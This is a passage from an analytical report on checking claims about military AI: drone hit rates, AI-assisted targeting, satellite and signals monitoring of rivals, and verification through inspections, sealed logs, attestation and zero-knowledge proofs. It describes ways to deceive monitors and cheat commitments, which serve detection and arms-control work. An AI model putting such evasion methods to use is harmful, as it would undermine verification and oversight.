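The German company Helsing sells an attack drone, the HX-2, whose software is supposed to keep it on target under jamming. Its record is unusually informative because outsiders have seen figures from both tests and combat. Helsing (2026) reports hit rates at or very close to 100 percent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. At the front in Ukraine, the HX-2 reached its target in 5 of 14 missions, or 36 percent, according to internal German defence ministry data described in Világgazdaság's *Az ukrán fronton tesztelik a fegyvert, amire a németek várnak* (2026).

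Helsing replied that so few missions do not give reliable statistics. The company is right that they cannot establish a precise hit rate, since 5 hits in 14 missions are consistent with anything from about 13 to 65 percent. But they do show that a rate near 100 percent did not carry over to those missions.

The reasons for the failures are less clear. Világgazdaság, a Hungarian newspaper that summarised Politico's reporting, attributes most of them to technical faults rather than Russian jamming. GeekWeek's *Niemieckie drony HX-2 są do bani?* lists an unstable video feed, limited automatic target detection and awkward touchscreen controls. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report based on a German presentation from November 2025 and on unnamed sources, three of whom said that jamming near the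 front cut the drones' links to their operators.

Some of these drones also lacked the AI components for terminal guidance, midcourse navigation and visual target acquisition, according to The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues*. A drone without them would probably fail if it lost contact with its operator. Whether it hit or missed, its results would be poor evidence about the complete software, so an evaluator needs to know which version was used on each mission.

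Failed take-offs may also change the figures. GeekWeek cites Bloomberg for a claim that only 25 percent of HX-2s launched successfully. If the 14 missions left out drones that never took off, and both figures applied to the same drones, only about 9 percent of the drones that crews tried to launch would have hit anything. Helsing denies a high failure rate at take-off. Forsal's *Niemiecki startup pod ścianą. Nowy dron oblał testy w Ukrainie* adds that neither country's defence ministry confirmed the contents of the presentation, although five people familiar with the tests did.

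Helsing also denied that Ukraine was holding back orders, and said the unit that tested the HX-2 had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones. Repeat orders are usually good evidence, because soldiers have little reason to ask for a weapon that wastes their time, but they are weaker evidence here because Germany pays for the drones. Still, demand seems to have lasted. Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, reported in October that interest was growing among Ukrainian units, so the version in use by then may well be better than the one that flew the 14 missions.

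In November 2026 the HX-2 completed trials with live warheads at Meppen, a German military range. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) describes this as a step towards the first deliveries and troop training. According to *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (Großwald, 2026), Germany's firm orders so far cover only qualification. That is a sensible way to buy a drone with such a record, provided that qualification tests it under jamming and with ordinary crews, as well as testing the warhead.

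### Anduril's Altius

Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, said in 2025 that the company's Altius drones had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars" of Russian equipment. The Defense Post contrasts this with interviews in which former staff, officials and drone operators in Ukraine said that results in the field fell short of such statements. It also reports that Russian jamming had caused problems for Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone.

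Anduril sent about 100 Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023, according to DroneXL (2025). If those were most of the drones used by the time Luckey spoke, the $200 million of damage he claimed would average about $2 million per drone sent, including any that missed. That is possible if they hit radars or air-defence launchers, but such losses often leave wreckage that others can photograph. A list of dates and places would make Luckey's claim much easier to check.

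There is little outside evidence. Britain, which bought more Altius drones for Ukraine's navy, says the navy is satisfied with them. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment. A photograph of a wrecked Altius-600M shows that the drone reached Ukraine but not whether it worked.

Reports in late 2025 also described crashes during American tests. An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that these were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests, and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. In Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company complains that a cluster of stories exaggerated a few setbacks. The complaint has some merit, since a prototype that never crashes is probably not being tested hard enough. But a crash count is incomplete without the number of flights, as a hit count is without the misses, and flight hours do not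 measure how often the Altius hits its target. Anduril could answer its critics by publishing the results of those hundreds of tests.

### The war with Iran

The United States reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began in February 2026. That is one target every 86 seconds. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says humans alone could not achieve this tempo.

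A large number of targets does not by itself prove that AI helped prepare them. If preparing one target takes an analyst ten hours, a thousand targets take 10,000 hours, which 50 analysts could complete in 25 eight-hour days before the war. The tempo of strikes is stronger evidence of AI's contribution if many of the targets were mobile or newly found, but the total does not show how many were.

There is better evidence that the American military used AI at all. In a statement broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, said that AI tools sifted data in seconds and that people always made the final decisions. RUSI cites reports that the military used Claude, Anthropic's language model, inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines data from many sources and has tools for identifying objects, comparing plans,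 assigning weapons and estimating civilian harm. Arab Reform Initiative cites the journalist Katrina Manson's figure of about 10,000 targets struck in Iran with Maven's help. That total could include both targets that AI proposed and targets for which staff only used Maven to assign an aircraft. RUSI considers the degree of human oversight unclear.

A high tempo of strikes does not measure accuracy either. If 2 percent of targets are wrong, 1,000 strikes hit 20 wrong places and 10,000 hit 200. If the speed leaves less time for checking and the error rate rises to 5 percent, 10,000 strikes hit 500. A missile can land exactly on its coordinates and still destroy the wrong building. Maven also includes tools for assessing strikes afterward, so an error in the data that put a building on the target list could carry over into the record of the result. An evaluator would need evidence from outside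 the system about what had been at the site.

An American strike on a school in Minab, early in the war, killed at least 160 people by most accounts. The sources do not establish that AI caused it. RUSI provisionally attributes the strike to faulty historical data, which it calls a human error, though it thinks AI tools were almost certainly involved somewhere in the process. Arab Reform Initiative writes that the system that proposed the target is widely accepted to have worked as designed, but this assumes that a system proposed it. Heidy Khlaaf, one of the two critics of general benchmarks, told Democracy Now! that it remained unclear whether AI had recommended the target and that outsiders could not trace this. Her position fits the public evidence best. The strike shows that the targeting process failed, but it is not yet evidence for or against any claim about a particular model.

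### Records for each sortie

The gaps in these cases are similar enough that an evaluator can list in advance what to request for every sortie.

| Record | Why the evaluator needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Serial number and software version | To know which program produced the result |
| Launches, failed launches and aborts, with reasons | To count every attempt |
| Hits, misses and unknown outcomes, with the evidence for each | To calculate a success rate and judge how far to trust it |
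| Link status throughout the flight | To separate the software's work from the operator's |
| Who or what proposed the target, and what the person saw and decided | To measure human help |

Suppose an army takes 100 drones to the front. Twenty fail at launch, ten abort and 70 attack, of which 35 hit. The link to the operator holds until impact in 40 of the attacks, and 28 of those hit. The link fails in the other 30, and 7 of those hit. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise a hit rate of 70 percent with a working link, or 50 percent across all attacks, but the army got hits from 35 percent of its drones. If the manufacturer claims that its AI defeats jamming, the relevant figure is the 23 percent hit rate when the link failed, which nobody can calculate without the link records.

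Records of human decisions need similar detail. At a congressional hearing reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person pressing it often lacks the time, information or means to challenge a recommendation. An evaluator should therefore check how long each decision took, what the screen showed and how many proposals people rejected. If an officer approved 500 targets in a row at four seconds each, every strike would have a human approval on file, but the software would in practice have chosen the targets.

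Armies will rarely hand over all of this during a war, and they could edit the records first unless the logs are tamper-resistant. A partial release is still useful if the evaluator chooses the sorties at random from a complete list. To check that the list is complete, the evaluator can compare it with the factory's delivery records. Every drone delivered should appear as launched, lost on the ground or still in storage, and the army should be able to show the evaluator the ones in storage.

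## Monitoring a rival from a distance

States can photograph a rival's test ranges, listen to its radios, read its purchase notices and recruit its officers as informants, even though the rival will not hand over its sortie records or let outsiders count its stored drones. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that these methods can show the broad shape of a state's AI effort, such as its investment in computers and power, but cannot reliably show which computations it runs. They find that limits on AI-enabled weapons are among the hardest to verify of the agreements they examine, and they expect only "limited" verifiability even after five years of serious work.

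The table shows what each source can reveal about a claimed drone swarm.

| Source | Existence | Autonomy | Performance | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | Good for airframes and buildings | Almost nothing | A little, from damaged targets | Good for anything parked outdoors |
| Intercepted control links | Good | The best remote source | Some, such as control range | Drones in the air at once |
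| Intercepted telemetry | Good | Only if the drone transmits its decisions | Good for flight, poor for recognition | Little |
| Purchase notices | A project, perhaps not a product | What the buyer wants | What the buyer wants | Quantity requested |
| Patents and papers | Research | The method | Laboratory scores | Nothing |
| Chip shipments | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | A rough limit on large-scale training |
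| Human sources | Good | Good | Good | Good, if the person has access and is honest |

Very sharp satellite images show about 30 centimetres per pixel. A seven-metre tank is about 23 pixels long in such an image, but a drone with a 1.2-metre wingspan is only four pixels wide. Analysts can therefore see the targets and launch trucks on a test range much better than the drones. If the targets stand on the same concrete pads in every picture for a year, the drones may have flown to stored coordinates. If crews keep moving the targets and covering them with netting, the army is probably testing target recognition.

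### Flight data from missiles

During the Cold War, some of the best evidence about a missile's performance came from its own instruments. Engineers can't count on recovering a test missile, so it transmits measurements as it flies, and anyone within range can record them. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), a history published by the US National Security Agency, lists what analysts wanted to know about Soviet missiles, including their range, accuracy, lifting power and reliability.

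Acceleration was especially useful. Adding it up over the powered flight and correcting for gravity gives the missile's final speed, which largely determines its range. Acceleration can also reveal payload. Suppose the last stage accelerates at 1.0 metre per second squared before it releases a warhead and at 1.1 afterwards. If the thrust is unchanged, the stage has lost about 9 percent of its mass (1 − 1.0 ÷ 1.1).

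According to Bernard, to get such numbers from a foreign signal, analysts had to confirm that the signal was telemetry, match it to a particular test and work out the test's purpose. They then had to establish which channel carried which measurement and how the instruments had coded it. *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, a document in the CIA's archive, puts the usual number of channels at 40 to 60.

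The 1972 SALT I agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union protected this kind of monitoring. Each side promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification by national technical means. The text did not define "national technical means", and Bernard thinks the vagueness was probably intentional.

From the mid-1970s the Soviets encrypted some of their channels. American negotiators did not seek a complete ban because they thought Moscow would refuse one. The SALT II treaty, signed in 1979, allowed encryption except where it impeded verification. An American participant who opposed the treaty calls this clause a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. The clause was hard to enforce because analysts who could not read a channel could hardly prove that it carried data relevant to the treaty, and a detailed complaint would have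 revealed to Moscow which signals the Americans relied on.

The Soviets could also avoid transmitting data at all. American officials quoted in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* described a "tape bucket", a capsule of recorded data that the missile dropped by parachute during flight. A ban on encryption would not have helped, because there was no signal to encrypt.

The 1991 START treaty went further, requiring both sides to exchange tapes of the telemetry broadcast during missile tests and limiting encryption. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Telemetry Protocol*, a party had to identify any period its tapes missed and explain the gap where possible. A declassified paper by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, recommended that the Soviets also keep transmitting at their existing power, since interception was only "adequate but not robust". Interception remained valuable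 because a state with its own recording can check whether the other side has edited the tape.

New START, the 2010 successor, reduced the exchange to no more than five launches a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). That ended the two countries' last treaty obligation to share flight data. Each can still intercept signals from the other's tests, but neither is required any longer to keep those signals readable.

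### What a drone swarm transmits

The nearest equivalent for a swarm would be each drone's log of what its camera detected, which target it chose and what messages it received. A rival is unlikely to intercept that log, because a drone that lands after a test can carry it back on a memory card. Onboard recording is ordinary practice for drones, unlike the Soviet tape bucket, which was an unusual device for a missile.

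The log would also be harder to trust than missile data, because another country can use radar to check a missile's reported acceleration, but no outside instrument can verify a log entry stating that software chose the target.

Two states could agree to exchange complete logs from, say, five exercises a year. Each would then reveal which vehicles its software missed, so armies would probably resist the exchange more than they resisted sharing missile tapes.

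Without an agreement, a rival can still measure how much data the drones transmit. If 100 drones each send the others a 50-byte status message ten times a second, they produce 0.4 megabits per second in total. If each drone instead sends video to a pilot at one megabit per second, the total is 100 megabits per second, 250 times as much. Analysts can see a difference of that size without decrypting the transmissions.

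### Radio traffic in an exercise

If an intelligence service records an exercise with such a swarm, steady video from every drone and matching commands sent back strongly suggest teleoperation, as they do on a test range. Video alone is weaker evidence, since commanders may just want to watch. If only three drones send video, pilots could be steering those three by camera but probably not the other 97.

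Silence is harder to interpret, partly because the receiver may be too far away. The distance at which two antennas can reach each other over flat ground is roughly

distance in kilometres = 4.1 × (√height of one + √height of the other), with heights in metres.

A receiver on a 25-metre mast can pick up radio signals from a drone flying at 100 metres from about 62 kilometres away. On an aircraft at 10,000 metres, the range is about 450 kilometres. A ballistic missile 1,000 kilometres up is above the horizon for receivers more than 3,000 kilometres away, which is why a station in Alaska could record Soviet tests. Signals from a drone exercise deep inland may reach only satellites. Before treating the absence of a signal as evidence, analysts should confirm that the same receiver picked up something else from the site, such as the radios in the launch trucks.

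If the drones really are radio-silent, software may be choosing their targets, but they may also be following a pre-set route or be controlled by pilots through fibre-optic cables. The example below uses invented probabilities. In it, after the silence is observed, a satellite or radar shows that a target vehicle moved after launch and that the drones turned towards its new position.

| Explanation | Belief at the start | Chance of silence if true | Belief after silence | Chance of following the moved target if true | Belief after both |
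| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote pilots | 60% | 5% | 9% | 70% | 23% |
| Pre-set route | 25% | 80% | 63% | 3% | 7% |
| Software on board chooses | 15% | 60% | 28% | 70% | 70% |

Radio silence nearly doubles the estimated probability of autonomy, but a pre-set route is still the most likely explanation. The turn towards the moved vehicle makes a pre-set route unlikely, but pilots steering by cable become a plausible explanation again. The service cannot order the rival to move a target, so it may have to watch many exercises before it sees one in which a target moves.

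### Computing capacity seen from orbit

Satellites are much better at measuring data centres, because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how this research group turns pictures into estimates. Its staff count the cooling units, measure their fans and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat they can remove. From this they calculate the power available to the computers. They infer the type of chip from sales and ownership records, and then

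number of chips = power for computers ÷ power per chip, including its share of the other equipment.

In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, had reached one gigawatt. Two days later Epoch AI published a satellite image and replied that the site would probably not reach that level until May. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* puts the cooling capacity visible in the imagery at only 350 megawatts. Outsiders could check the claim without Musk's help because it gave a specific figure that they could compare with equipment visible from above.

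In November 2026 Epoch AI applied the method to Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the computers there can draw 170 megawatts. The researchers judged whether each building was running from colour smears left by turning fans, and in some pictures from water vapour or parked cars. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the estimate implies about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Each 910C has about 76 percent of the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a common yardstick, so the site's total equals about 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts this at 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

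Epoch checked its cooling figure against the capacity of other equipment at the site. Xataka reports cooling for 286 megawatts across four buildings, one of them not yet operating, compared with 304 megawatts at the electrical substation and 230 from backup generators. These figures are close enough to rule out a gross error. Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. That margin turns the 7 percent into a range of roughly 5 to 10 percent, not counting any error about the chips or Colossus 2. Larger mistakes do happen, as when Epoch calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building because it had misidentified the cooling system.

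The Horinger estimate implies a limit on how large a model anyone could train at that site alone. The chips can perform at most about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. If a training run used all of them for 90 days at 40 percent efficiency, it would complete about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A run needing ten times as many operations would take two and a half years.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that China had access to computing power equivalent to 4.6 million H100 chips, about a million of them through foreign cloud services. Horinger has less than 2 percent of that total. Satellite images also can't show who is using the chips or for what.

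The data-centre estimate hardly matters for a small model on a drone. Suppose training a tank recogniser takes eight H100s for a week. That equals about one minute of Horinger's total capacity and four seconds of Colossus 2's, so the Americans' fourteenfold advantage would save them less than a minute. The army would be limited instead by how many pictures of tanks it had and how many test flights it could make. The estimates matter more for claims about large models that plan operations or write code, although an army can also use a model that somebody else trained.

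### Chinese purchase notices

Armies advertise for suppliers, and researchers have collected thousands of requests from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. It cites requests for servers that could run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen in a command system. It also reports that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit visited the headquarters of the AI developer Zhipu several times, most recently in August. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed, so the visits are evidence of contact but don't show that a product exists.

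In July, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI systems for defence. Such work shows what researchers are trying, which may be years ahead of what soldiers have. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes a study of tenders from 2019 to 2025 in which the PLA sought Nvidia hardware through a network of institutions and companies.

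In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick reported in April finding hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware in public notices. One laboratory wanted sixteen H100s to model how objects appear to infrared and other sensors. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. They accept that the notices do not support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted, but still conclude that there is "little doubt" it is moving quickly to develop and deploy military AI. The notices are much better evidence of development than of deployment. The article also argues for tighter export controls, and the case for those is stronger if the PLA is moving quickly.

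The largest of these studies is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which draws on more than 9,000 unclassified requests from 2023 and 2024. Most of the projects reviewed had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. None of the requests was for a major weapon system. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. That request is evidence of ambition, but since armies seldom advertise for something they already have, it is also mild evidence that the buyer could not yet do this.

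Contract awards are stronger evidence than requests because a company has promised to deliver. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined awards and found that state-owned companies still led AI-related military procurement, but newer suppliers also played a substantial part. An award does not show that the product worked. Later orders for spare parts, repairs or operator training would be better evidence that soldiers are using it.

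Chinese suppliers make stronger claims than the notices can support. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that an institute of CETC, a state-owned electronics company, said China was moving from small demonstrations of swarms to systematic deployment. The institute also warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. The warning is more credible than the claim about deployment, since a supplier gains little from making it.

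### Reports from inside

A well-placed spy can learn what a satellite can't, such as whether officers choose the targets and how many tests the army left out of its reports. But even an authentic stolen document can contain false information. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) argues that political control in the PLA makes honest reporting dangerous. Officers who fear punishment may exaggerate their units' readiness, and Lim warns that military AI would then work from false data.

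Officers who exaggerate results to their superiors would also mislead a foreign intelligence service. If a colonel exaggerates by telling a general that a swarm hit nine targets out of ten, a spy in the general's office will pass on that figure in good faith. The service would do better to steal raw test logs and repair orders than summaries written for superiors.

### Deceiving the monitors

A state that knows how its rivals watch it can control what they find, for example by blocking their view. *Violating SALT*, a Cold War paper from the Heritage Foundation, an advocacy group, cites reports that the Soviets jammed American satellites during missile tests. The group used these reports to argue for an American anti-satellite weapon, so the reports need support from other sources.

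An army can also create false evidence. It can steer a swarm through cables to make it look autonomous, or hide a swarm's autonomy by broadcasting meaningless encrypted video and commands, which would look much like teleoperation to anyone who cannot decrypt them. It can also schedule a two-hour exercise between satellite passes. Epoch's Horinger entry lists only seven high-resolution images. That is enough to follow a building over three years, but so few images would almost certainly miss a particular drone flight.

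A false purchase notice costs almost nothing, while a fake data centre needs real cooling towers, a substation and a source of heat large enough to produce vapour. The easiest evidence to collect is often also the easiest to fake, and it can disappear once people notice it. The requests behind the *Wish List* are no longer online, and the paper withholds references to individual documents, so other researchers cannot easily check them.

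### Checking one source against another

Bernard writes that no single technical sensor could answer the questions about Soviet missiles, and that analysts had to combine several kinds of data. How much this helps depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose an analyst thinks a claim has a 30 percent chance of being true, then receives a report that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The analyst's estimate should rise to 63 percent. A second report of the same strength should raise it to 87 percent if the source is independent, but should leave it at 63 percent if it only repeats the first.

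Repeated evidence is easy to miss in the procurement studies. The account of the November congressional report quotes the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" from requests for a cyber training system. McFaul and Bresnick had already quoted both phrases in April, from a notice that a unit in Anhui Province published in March 2025. The two accounts probably rest on the same notice and, if so, are a single piece of evidence.

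Two estimates of China's computing capacity come closer to a cross-check. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented foreign capacity, and got the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s. A colleague instead estimated how much computing Chinese users need and got 2.8 million. They did not share their results until both had finished.

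The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The demand estimate starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100s and assumes that 20 percent of China's chips are in use at any moment. The author considers 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would give a total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. Six months later, the Institute for Progress published a figure of 4.6 million. China may have added many chips in between, but the three estimates may also count different things. An analyst would have to compare their assumptions before using any of them.

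The best evidence about a claimed swarm is a combination that the rival could produce falsely only by faking several unrelated things at once. Satellite pictures of moved targets, radio recordings from the same afternoon and a later order for replacement drones reflect the work of different parts of an army. To fake all three, the rival would have to coordinate the range crew, the signals unit and the purchasing office, and each extra person who knew about the deception might reveal it.

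## Inspections, sealed records and cryptographic proof

An evaluator learns little about a rival's software from satellites and radio receivers. It can learn more if the claimant helps. Claimants sometimes have reason to help, since a company wants to sell its product and a state may want its neighbours to believe that its drones cannot attack without approval.

Under the INF Treaty of 1987, American inspectors could tell which missile was inside a closed canister without seeing how the Soviets built their warheads. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and Fujimoto and Benz describe the two as identical from the outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so they gave off neutrons in different patterns, which inspectors could measure with a detector beside the canister.

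The neutron reading settled one narrow question, and the owner could not change the result without rebuilding the missile. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. A hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, identifies a model much as a serial number would. But two models that differ in a single weight have different hashes even if they behave alike, so a hash cannot show whether an unknown model is permitted or banned. Running the model on test footage is closer to the neutron reading because it measures behaviour, though the owner may have trained the model to fail the test. Researchers are also trying to infer what a network does from its internal structure, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the results would not yet convince all experts.

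Most proposals address only questions that are easier to answer than what a model can do. These include whether the model has access to a weapon's firing controls and whether it is the same model that passed an earlier test.

### Inspecting the trigger

The CSET report *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes that inspectors look only at the parts of a weapon that AI must not control. The owner opens these parts, called verification zones. Everything else is a quarantine zone, which stays closed, and inspectors assume it contains AI.

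In a drone that drops bombs, the bomb release is a verification zone, and the navigation and target recognition software stays in quarantine. The inspector traces every wire and message that can reach the release. The drone passes if a command to drop can come only from the operator's receiver, along a path the inspector can examine, and fails if one can come from the quarantine zone. A short program called a checkpoint can filter messages between the zones. It might let the recognition software send a target's coordinates but block any command to drop. An inspector could read such a program in full, which nobody can usefully do with a neural network.

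Inspecting only a limited zone of a weapon reduces the work, but it suits some weapons much better than others. A loitering munition attacks by flying into its target, so the software that steers it also delivers the explosive. Inspectors would have to include the fuse in the zone and check that the fuse arms only after an operator approves a particular target. If the operator arms the fuse at launch, the inspection can't show whether the operator or the software chose the target.

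Mittelsteadt also expects owners to keep the operating system closed. That seems risky where the checkpoint is a program, because an operating system can usually alter the programs that run under it. Separate wiring or a separate chip would be safer. Mittelsteadt accepts that many current weapons are too interconnected to divide into zones and expects states to build the zones into new designs over many years.

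Even a perfect checkpoint shows only where a command entered the drone. A script at the control station could send the approval in place of a person, and formally proved code has the same weakness. Harack and colleagues point out that cheating this way makes the drone depend on its data link, which reduces its range and resistance to jamming. An inspection is still useful if it forces a cheat to accept those limits.

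Inspectors could instead check the hardware for AI chips. If the part of the drone that controls the weapon has no AI chip and no connection to one, AI probably does not control the weapon. Mittelsteadt recommends doing this check before asking to see software, but warns that small drones may manage with an ordinary processor. That warning matters more now than in 2021, because an ordinary processor can run a detection model as small as Scaleout's, though more slowly. Finding a chip is also inconclusive. For example, the Jetson computers in recovered Russian drones could have been there for navigation.

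### Choosing rules that inspectors can check

Treaty drafters can make inspection easier by choosing what to limit. Lamberth and Scharre list three possibilities: intrusive inspections, limits on features or behaviour that outsiders can observe, and limits on computing hardware.

| Limit | What an inspector does | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI control of weapon release | Opens the drone and traces the commands | The owner can change the software afterwards |
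| Maximum size, weight or payload | Weighs and measures the drone | It restricts piloted drones as well |
| Maximum computing hardware | Counts chips in data centres | A tank recogniser needs very few |

Weighing a drone is the closest equivalent to the neutron reading, because it takes minutes and reveals little. But inspectors can't tell from a drone's weight whether it chooses its own targets. Lamberth and Scharre add that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, partly because each side can more easily see what the other has agreed to. A ban on all small armed drones would at least have that clarity.

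### Commitments and sealed records

A cryptographic commitment lets a claimant fix the contents of a file now and reveal them later. The claimant hands over the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents. Mittelsteadt puts the Book of Genesis, nearly 40,000 words, through the common hash function SHA-256 and gets 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the hash or to find two texts with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

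A company that receives the hash of an evaluator's test plan can work out the plan if there are few enough possibilities to try. For example, three vehicles can stand on twelve spots in 1,320 ways, and the company could hash every arrangement in well under a second to find the one that matches. To prevent this, the evaluator should add a long random number to the plan before hashing it, and reveal both afterwards.

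A company could also cheat by committing to twenty different models and later opening only the commitment to the one that did well. If each model had a 10 percent chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A public register with one numbered entry per trial prevents this kind of cheating.

In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed compliance measures for autonomous weapons based on records of how armies use them. In the version that Harack and colleagues describe, the army keeps a secret log of each engagement and gives outsiders only a cryptographic commitment to it, a code computed by hashing the log. If investigators later question a strike, the army shows them the log for that strike and they hash it. If the result matches the code received on the day of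 the strike, nobody has edited the log since.

An army would not want to reveal how many strikes it makes. With a hash tree, it could send a single code every evening, whether it had made five strikes or 500. The army hashes each file to get a code, joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one code is left. That code commits the army to every file in the tree. With 500 files, the army can later prove that a particular one was included by revealing nine other codes, which take up less than 300 bytes.

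The seal shows that nobody changed the record later, but not that it was true to begin with. An officer could log an approval that never took place, or leave out a strike altogether. Investigators would need to compare the sealed files with other evidence, such as craters, drone serial numbers and factory deliveries. Drones that blow up also destroy their logs. If a person steers the drone by video, the control station keeps a copy, but a drone flying in radio silence may send nothing. Even if it transmitted a 32-byte code before impact, the code would be useless without the file. Sealed records therefore work best for attacks in which a person took part, and poorly for the autonomous attacks that worry other states most.

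### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which software it is running. The manufacturer gives the chip a private key, a secret number that should never leave the chip, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the chip's signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.

When the device starts, the chip hashes the software as it loads. The evaluator sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash and returns both. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the claimant registered. Without the random number, a claimant could record a response while the registered software was loaded and replay it after loading different software.

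Harack and colleagues report that some leading AI chips already have features of this kind, which companies use for "confidential computing", where a customer's data stays hidden from the machine's owner. Attestation is fast enough for everyday use. But the evaluator has to trust the manufacturer, and also that the owner, who may have the chip in a laboratory for months, has not extracted the key.

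Mittelsteadt suggests another way to detect changed software, which needs no key. Running electronics give off faint radio waves, and a sensor fixed to the drone could learn the normal pattern and report any departure from it. DARPA-funded researchers detected malicious software this way more than 99 percent of the time. An inspector would also need to know the false alarm rate. If one check in a thousand gave a false alarm, checking 2,000 drones daily would produce about two false accusations a day. Chips also change with age, and nearby radar or power lines could disturb the reading. Harack and colleagues call the idea very speculative and doubt it would work against a state trying to defeat it.

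### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a textbook example, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. The friend puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers he is convinced, but he still does not know which ball is red.

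For a neural network, the statement to be proved is that a particular committed model produced this output from this picture. The model computes the output through a long chain of additions and multiplications. In a simplified version of the proof, the company encodes the whole chain as a polynomial, an expression like 3x² + 2x + 1 but far longer. A mistake anywhere in the chain gives a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so the evaluator checks the result at a randomly chosen point. If the degree is a billion and there are about 10⁷⁶ points to choose from, a false calculation passes less than once in 10⁶⁷ attempts. Further steps disguise the numbers so that the evaluator learns nothing about the weights beyond what the output reveals.

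A cryptographic proof rests on mathematics alone, so the evaluator need not trust any chip, but producing the proof is slow. Of the two methods, Harack and colleagues consider only attestation fast enough for large-scale use. The 2024 zkLLM paper, which presents a proof method for language models, reports taking just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. A drone's recognition model is thousands of times smaller, but it runs on every camera frame. A 320-second mission at 30 frames a second contains 9,600 frames. If each frame took ten seconds to prove, proving the whole flight would take about 27 hours.

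Checking a random sample is quicker. Proofs for 300 frames would take 50 minutes and have a 95 percent chance of exposing a company that had falsified one frame in a hundred. If the company had falsified only one frame, the chance of catching it would be just 3 percent, and one false frame may be enough to send the drone to the wrong vehicle. The evaluator should therefore demand proofs for all the frames just before the drone chose its target and for a random sample of the rest. The company must commit to its outputs before it learns which frames the evaluator will pick.

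### A trial with a secret model

The test plan for the Swedish drone required Scaleout to hand over everything the drone would run. If the invented drone company refuses to do this because the buyer also funds one of its competitors, the two sides could run the following trial instead.

1. They agree on the claim and the pass mark. With 46 flights and no more than one miss, the result supports a hit rate of at least 90 percent.
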